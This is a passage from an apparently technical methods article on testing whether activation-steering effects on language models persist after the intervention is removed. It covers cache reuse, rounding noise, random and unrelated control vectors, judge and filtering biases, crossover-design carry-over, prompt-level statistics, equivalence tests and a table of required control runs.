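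Serving software can cause errors in both directions if it looks up cache entries by their tokens alone. If a prompt is processed under steering and then sent again for the baseline run, the baseline run loads the steered entries. This moves it towards the released run, and the smaller difference between them looks like recovery. Re-encoding can fail the same way if the experimenter sends the steered text back to be processed cleanly but the software returns the steered cache. The model's behaviour then stays the same, and the experimenter wrongly concludes that the text carried the whole effect.

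Turning off cache reuse prevents both errors. Running the baseline once before any steering and again afterwards tests whether it worked.

### Rounding and the zero-strength run

Rounding can cause differences between runs on different hardware, as it can between cached and re-encoded runs. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, tested four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on twelve combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size (the number of prompts processed together). The models always took the most probable token, so exact arithmetic would have given the same answer in all twelve combinations.

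Across the settings, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition maths problems, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points (about three problems) in BF16 and zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The length of the model's answer to a given problem also varied in BF16, with an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which doesn't write long chains of reasoning, the figures were 1.71 points and 211 tokens. Rounding noise may therefore be worst in long reasoning, where an experimenter would look for late effects of steering.

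In one pair of answers, the differences began after identical text, where one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the other gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The log-odds between the two words differed by 0.125. The cached change in Huang and Liu's experiment moved the log-odds between two digits by 0.42, only about three times as much. This does not cast doubt on their result, because exchanging all the altered entries reproduced the other run exactly. But an experimenter who ran the steered and clean versions on different hardware could mistake a rounding difference for a weak effect of the cache.

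The number format can also change a model's answers. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) compared BF16 with FP16, another 16-bit format, on the same hardware in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, and found that between 49% and 100% of answers differed, depending on the model and test. Under deterministic settings, repeated runs in the same format were bit-for-bit identical, so repeating a run can't reveal this kind of error.

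Most of the differences started at near-ties between the scores of the top two tokens. On 100 maths problems with the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama, 59 answers diverged. The median gap between the two scores was about 0.00001 in those answers and 5.9 in matched answers that agreed. Steering could therefore change how often rounding noise alters an answer, by making near-ties more or less common.

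Runs should use the same format, hardware and batch size. This is difficult with a hosted model, because its batch size depends on how many other people are using it. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (He, 2025) identifies this changing batch size as the main reason hosted models give different answers to the same request.

The zero-strength run measures the noise that remains. The experimenter attaches the hook with c = 0, detaches it at the usual token, and then copies or re-encodes the cache exactly as in the released run. The vector adds nothing, so any difference from the baseline run comes from the procedure. Leaving the hook off would be a weaker control, because a hook can change the number format or cause the software to use a different calculation method even when it adds zero.

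If re-encoding changes the next ten tokens in 45% of steered runs and 30% of zero-strength runs, the experimenter has evidence of cache carry-over in only about 15% of runs. Steered text may contain more or fewer near-ties than unsteered text, so a better control feeds the steered text to an unsteered model twice, once token by token and once in a single pass. This control uses the same text as the steered run, and its two passes differ only in how the model builds the cache.

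Researchers should find out what causes a large noise floor before they subtract it. Chodavarapu and Xu attribute all their differences between cached and uncached runs to rounding. But in the first layer of Mistral 7B, at an early generated token, the activations from the two runs had a cosine similarity of only 0.015, meaning they were almost unrelated. They measured a rounding error of only about 0.036% in a single dot product, which should leave the activations nearly parallel. The two runs had therefore probably already chosen different tokens or differed in some other way.

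### The size and direction of the vector

A large enough change to a model's activations in almost any direction may alter what the model writes, and some of that effect may persist after the intervention is removed. If so, the experiment has measured the lasting effect of disturbing the model in general, rather than the persistence of a particular concept.

Steering vectors can be much larger than the natural changes in a model's activations. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve compared each vector's length with the natural change in activation between a prompt with shuffled examples and the same prompt with correct ones. The vector for putting verbs into the past tense in Qwen had a length of 210.80, 77 times the median natural change of 2.74. The vector for English-to-Spanish translation in Llama was 26 times the natural change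 (20.22 against 0.78).

Scaling the vectors down to the natural size almost eliminated their effects, which fell from 0.544 to 0.007 in Qwen and from 0.824 to 0.017 in Llama. These figures use the earlier scale, where 1 is the gain from correct activations at every remaining layer. Shih and colleagues chose each task, layer and strength because it gave a strong effect, so the ratios of 77 and 26 may not be typical.

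To test whether size alone explains an effect, an experimenter can replace v with a random vector of the same length:

r = ‖v‖ · u/‖u‖

Here u is a vector of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution. In Qwen2.5-7B, whose residual stream has 3,584 dimensions, the cosine between r and v typically has a magnitude of about 0.017, so r has almost no component along v. A single random vector could still have an unusual effect by chance, so the experimenter needs several.

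Shih and colleagues added a random vector and three meaningful ones, all the same length as v. The meaningful vectors were the natural change on the same prompt, the average natural change on other prompts, and the steering vector for a different task.

| Vector added, all of equal length | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector for the task | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Three other meaningful vectors | 0.612 to 0.665 | All four comparison vectors: −0.316 to 0.085 |
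| Random vector | 0.175 | Included above |

In Llama, only the vector for the task worked, but in Qwen the other meaningful vectors worked at least as well. The random vector in Qwen had about a third of the steering vector's effect, so a random control alone would have made the steering vector look much more specific to its task than it was. Experiments therefore also need a control vector for an unrelated concept.

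Random vectors also produced some of the successes in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, a study of mathematical reasoning by Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026). They had models solve grade-school maths problems step by step and saved the activations. They then told the model to answer without showing steps, replaced the activation at the last prompt token with a saved one, and let the model write freely. Llama 3.1 8B got only 8.7% of the problems right when it answered directly, but at least one replacement led to the right answer for 99.5% of the problems.

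The researchers then took about 65,000 successful replacements from 100 problems and rotated each inserted activation away from its original direction without changing its length. At a cosine similarity of 0.5 to the original, 67.0% still led to the right answer, compared with 33.3% at 0.25 and 20.7% with a random direction. Most of the successes therefore depended on what the activation contained, but random content was enough for about a fifth of them.

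The control covered only replacements that had originally succeeded, so that fifth is not the overall success rate of random vectors. It may also include problems that the model would have solved without any intervention. The 99.5% figure needs its own control, in which random vectors get the same number of attempts, because the researchers had many chances to succeed on each problem. Even if each attempt had only a 1% chance of working, at least one of 500 independent attempts would succeed 99% of the time.

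Matching a control vector's length is not always enough when testing persistence. Suppose a cheerful-tone vector raises the share of cheerful answers by 0.60 at removal and 0.30 later, while a random vector of the same length raises it by 0.02 and then 0.01. The comparison shows that length alone does not make the model cheerful, but it can't show whether cheerfulness persists unusually well, because the random vector produced almost none that could have persisted.

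A vector for formal writing would help more if the experimenter set its strength to change formality by about 0.60 at removal. The experimenter could then score both sets of answers for formality and cheerfulness. If the answers stayed formal after the formal vector was removed but were no more cheerful than baseline, the cheerfulness that remained after the first vector was removed could not be a general effect of strong steering.

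### Broken text and unreliable detectors

Incoherent text can count as either persistence or recovery, depending on the scoring method. If a model steered towards Chinese repeats one Chinese character, a detector for Chinese text will classify the output as persistence. If a model steered towards cheerfulness produces meaningless fragments, a detector for cheerful words will classify the output as recovery.

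One of Liu's coherence checks was the distinct-bigram ratio, the number of different pairs of neighbouring words divided by the total number of pairs. "The cat the cat the cat" has five pairs, of which two are different, so it scores 0.40. Repeating "the cat" ten times gives 2/19, or 0.11. Liu's threshold was 0.30, so the short version would pass and the long one would fail, although both are equally incoherent.

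Chinese has no spaces between words, so the ratio is always 1.0 and can't be used. Liu measured the variety of characters instead. A test of whether a model returns from Chinese to English would therefore have to switch coherence checks just as the model recovers. An experimenter should first run each check on ordinary text in its own language, to confirm that both reject about the same share. Neither check catches fluent text that has drifted away from the question.

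A detector can also fail on good text. When Liu gave the model worked examples of multiplication, the score for the arithmetic neuron fell, although the neuron still made the model multiply on all twelve prompts. The examples had led the model to write longer explanations, which the detector did not recognise. If the same change in format had happened after the intervention was removed, the drop in score would have looked like recovery. In another test, the neuron seemed to have no effect because the detector could read only one of twelve baseline answers. Allowing longer answers fixed the problem.

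Disruption can also resemble the intended change. Liu looked for a neuron that would make a model sort numbers in descending order when the prompt asked for ascending order. The best neuron appeared to do this on two of twelve lists, but both lists already began with their largest number, and many unrelated neurons had the same effect on them. On lists that began with another number, the interventions scrambled up to 62% of the answers. A detector that counted every answer not in ascending order as successful steering would have included these scrambled answers.

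A safer scoring system sorts answers into four groups: the steered behaviour, the baseline behaviour, other coherent text and incoherent text. Recovery then requires a rise in the baseline behaviour, not just a fall in the steered one.

### What the judge reads

A judge who sees the steered opening may let it influence the score for the text that follows. After a cheerful paragraph, a neutral sentence can seem warm, which makes the effect appear to persist when it hasn't. The same sentence can also seem cold by contrast, which makes the model appear to have recovered. The experimenter should therefore hide the opening from the judge as well as leave it out of the score, and present the continuations in random order without labels showing which run they came from.

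Sometimes the judge needs the opening to understand the continuation. The experimenter can then measure how much the opening changes the judge's scores by attaching the same continuations from baseline runs to both cheerful and neutral openings. If these continuations score 0.12 after neutral openings and 0.20 after cheerful ones, the cheerful openings alone raise the score by about 0.08.

Changes can also be missed when scores are near the top or bottom of their range. Suppose steering raises the log-odds of a French word to 6, and after removal they fall to 3. The probability falls only from 99.8% to 95.3%, so the effect appears to persist almost fully even though the log-odds have halved. At the bottom of the range, log-odds of −12 in the baseline run and −8 in the released run both give a probability close to zero. No French appears in either run, so the experimenter may report recovery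 despite a remaining difference of 4 in the log-odds. Experimenters can avoid both problems by choosing prompts where the measured behavior occurs at a moderate rate, or by measuring the log-odds directly.

### Discarding incoherent answers

Excluding incoherent answers after seeing the results can create false recovery, because steering may make the answers it affects most incoherent. Suppose a cheerful-tone vector raises the chance of a cheerful answer from 0.10 to 0.70 on half of 100 prompts and from 0.10 to 0.20 on the other half. The average effect is 0.35.

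Now suppose that nothing fades after removal, but 40 of the 50 sensitive answers become incoherent and the experimenter discards them. The average effect in the remaining 60 is

(10 × 0.60 + 50 × 0.10) / 60 = 0.18

The overall effect seems to have halved, although it hasn't changed on any individual prompt. Removing the same 40 prompts from the baseline run doesn't correct this, because the less sensitive prompts still dominate.

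The same problem occurs in medical trials. *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs* (Ho and Min, 2025) gives the example of a cancer treatment that keeps alive some very ill patients who would otherwise have died before the second stage. Comparing only the survivors at that stage would be misleading, because the treatment affects who survives.

An experimenter can keep all 100 prompts and calculate the range of possible effects. About 17 of the 60 coherent answers are cheerful. If none of the other 40 would have been cheerful, the rate is 0.17, and if all would have been, it is 0.57. Subtracting the baseline rate of 0.10 gives an effect between 0.07 and 0.47. The range is wide but contains the true effect of 0.35, while the filtered estimate was about half the true effect.

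It is safer to discard only answers that were already incoherent when the steering was removed. The released and continuous runs are identical up to that point, so the filter removes the same cases from both. The result then applies only to answers that were coherent when the steering stopped.

### Why waiting does not clean a cache

Experiments on people have long had to deal with effects that outlast their cause. In a crossover experiment, each person receives both the treatment and the control condition, one after the other, and the researchers randomise the order. Carry-over is the influence of the first condition on the result in the second. Ho and Min define it as

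C(z₁→z₂) = Y(z₁, z₂) − Y(z₂)

Here Y(z₁, z₂) is the second result after condition z₁ and then z₂, and Y(z₂) is what that result would have been without the first condition. If 1 means steering and 0 means no steering, C(1→0) is the persistence that activation experiments measure, which researchers using crossover designs usually want to eliminate.

Randomising the order removes the bias only if carry-over is equal in both directions. When it isn't, the comparison in the second period gives

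treatment effect + C(0→1) − C(1→0)

Suppose each conversation contains one steered and one unsteered reply, and the steered reply comes first in half of the conversations. Steering raises cheerfulness by 0.40 in the steered reply and by 0.25 in an unsteered reply that follows it, while an unsteered reply has no effect on a later steered one. The difference between steered and unsteered replies is then 0.40 among first replies but only 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15 among second replies, which averages to 0.275. This average underestimates the steering effect because the unsteered replies that come second still contain some of it.

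Medical researchers often add a washout period, in which they wait for the first treatment to wear off. They can estimate how long this takes from how fast the body clears the drug. Ho and Min warn that waiting may not remove indirect effects. For example, people who take a drug that lowers blood sugar might start exercising more and continue after the drug has left their bodies.

A language model has no process that clears an intervention as the body clears a drug. Filler text added before the measurement leaves the steered cache entries and the steered words in place, and its tokens can pass on the influence of both, as described earlier. In a model that attends only to recent tokens, the original entries can eventually no longer be attended to, but entries influenced by them may remain. The filler is therefore a second intervention that can hide or prolong the effect of the first.

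Researchers can branch a model's run from a saved copy, as in the comparison of released and continuous runs, but they can't do this with people. The copy has to include the text, the cache, any recurrent state and the state of the random-number generator. Ho and Min point out that a standard crossover experiment never includes people who receive the control twice or the treatment twice. With a model, researchers can run all four sequences of control and treatment on the same prompt.

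| First stage | Second stage | Run |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Baseline |
| On | On | Continuous |
| On | Off | Released |
| Off | On | Late start |

The optional late-start run shows how strong the steering is when it first starts at the removal point. The experimenter branches once before steering begins and again at removal. These are parallel runs rather than successive treatments of one subject, so they need no washout period.

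### Prompts, not answers

Generating many answers to the same prompt produces less evidence than their number suggests. Suppose an experimenter generates 50 released continuations for each of 20 prompts, and answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3. With m answers per prompt and a correlation of ρ between them, the variance of the average is larger than for independent answers by a factor of

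1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7

The 1,000 answers therefore give about as much precision as 64 independent ones. Using 500 prompts with two answers each would reduce the factor to 1.3 and give about as much precision as 770 independent answers. Tokens within an answer are usually even more closely related, so counting each one as a separate observation would exaggerate the precision further.

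The simplest remedy is to average all answers to a prompt before comparing the runs. Mehrafarin and colleagues did this when they compared layers and word types. They first calculated a success rate for each problem, so every problem had equal weight. The 65,000 replacements in their random-vector control came from only 100 problems, so a margin of error that treated them as independent would be far too small.

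Using the same prompts in every run allows paired comparisons. If the scores from two runs have equal variance and correlate at 0.8 across prompts, their difference has a fifth of the variance it would have with separate sets of prompts, so each run needs only a fifth as many prompts for the same precision. When the model samples its answers, giving paired runs the same random numbers at each step can strengthen the correlation. Chodavarapu and Xu did this so that their cached and uncached runs would not differ merely because of the random draw.

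Shih and colleagues calculated their intervals with a paired bootstrap. Each repetition draws 64 prompts at random from the original 64, allowing repeats, and keeps all the results for each chosen prompt together. It then divides the average effect by the average reference effect. The middle 95% of the ratios from 2,000 repetitions form the interval. A persistence experiment can use the same method for a retention ratio, so that the interval includes uncertainty in the denominator.

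Such an interval covers variation between prompts, but not between steering vectors. Shih and colleagues tested one task in each model for this comparison, so using more prompts would not show whether the result holds for other tasks. To generalise across concepts, an experimenter needs to test many concepts and resample them along with the prompts.

### Many time points

Testing for an effect at many points after removal raises the chance of a false positive. With 20 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one is 64%. Tests at neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the real figure would be lower, but reporting only the most striking point will still exaggerate the effect.

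If recovery is defined as the point where the difference from baseline is no longer statistically significant, smaller experiments will tend to show faster recovery. Suppose the true effect starts at 0.40 and halves every 50 tokens. With a standard error of 0.10, it typically stops being significant after about 51 tokens. Four times as many prompts would halve the standard error and move that point to about 101 tokens, even though the model behaves the same way.

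Choosing one main time point in advance avoids most of these problems. If the whole curve matters, the experimenter can bootstrap over prompts, keeping each prompt's curve intact. For each resample, the experimenter records the largest deviation from the original curve, measured in standard errors. The 95th percentile of those deviations sets the width of a band that should contain the whole true curve 95% of the time.

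### Testing for recovery

A non-significant difference does not prove recovery, because the experiment may have been too small to detect the effect. To support a claim of recovery, an experimenter needs an equivalence test, which checks whether the remaining difference is small enough to ignore. The experimenter chooses a margin δ before seeing the results, then tests two hypotheses, that the difference is at least δ and that it is at most −δ. Rejecting both at the 5% level means the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −δ and δ.

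Suppose the margin is 0.05 and the released run is 0.03 above baseline in two experiments of different sizes.

| Standard error | 95% interval | 90% interval | Different from zero? | Equivalent to baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | −0.05 to 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.10 | Not shown | Not shown |
| 0.01 | 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.05 | Yes | Yes |

The first experiment is inconclusive. The second shows that an effect remains but is smaller than the margin, so the model has recovered for practical purposes.

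The one-layer replacements by Shih and colleagues, described earlier, are a real example, although they do not concern persistence. The 95% interval for the effect, as a fraction of the reference effect, ran from 0.005 to 0.023 in Qwen and from −0.041 to 0.005 in Llama. The effect is therefore statistically significant only in Qwen, but an equivalence test with a margin of 0.05 would count it as negligible in both models.

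The margin has to be larger than the noise in the zero-strength run, and it should be small compared with the effect at removal. If the effect at removal is 0.10, a margin of 0.05 would count an effect that had shrunk by just over half as recovery. A smaller margin requires more prompts. If the paired difference has a standard deviation of 0.40 and the true difference is zero, an experiment needs about 550 prompts for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 0.05. Liu's release tests used twelve prompts, enough to detect a large language effect but far too few to establish recovery this precisely.

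To show that recovery lasts, the experimenter can choose several late time points and require equivalence at every one. This needs no correction for multiple tests, because a false claim of recovery would require every test to succeed. But it makes a true recovery harder to demonstrate.

### The minimum set of runs

All runs below use the same prompts, number format, hardware and batch size. If the outcome is the model's own report of an intervention, each run also needs control questions.

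| Run | What the experimenter does | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, before and after the steered runs | Leaves the hook off throughout | Behaviour that would have appeared anyway; if the two baselines differ, a leftover hook or a reused cache is likely |
| Zero-strength | Attaches the hook with c = 0 and follows the full removal procedure | Rounding and other side effects of the procedure |
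| Released | Steers, saves the state, detaches the hook and continues one copy | Nothing by itself, since this is the run under test |
| Continuous | Continues another copy of the same saved state with the hook on | Fading unrelated to removal, through the difference in changes |
| Re-encoded | Recomputes the cache from the steered text without the hook | The steered cache as the cause of any effect that remains |
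| Cache-only, from the two-by-two test | Steers the model while it reads the baseline opening, then detaches the hook | The steered text as the cause of any effect that appears |
| Released, with several random vectors | Uses vectors of the same length as v | The size of the push as a sufficient explanation |
| Released, with an unrelated concept | Uses a vector with a similarly strong effect on its own behaviour | A general after-effect of strong steering |
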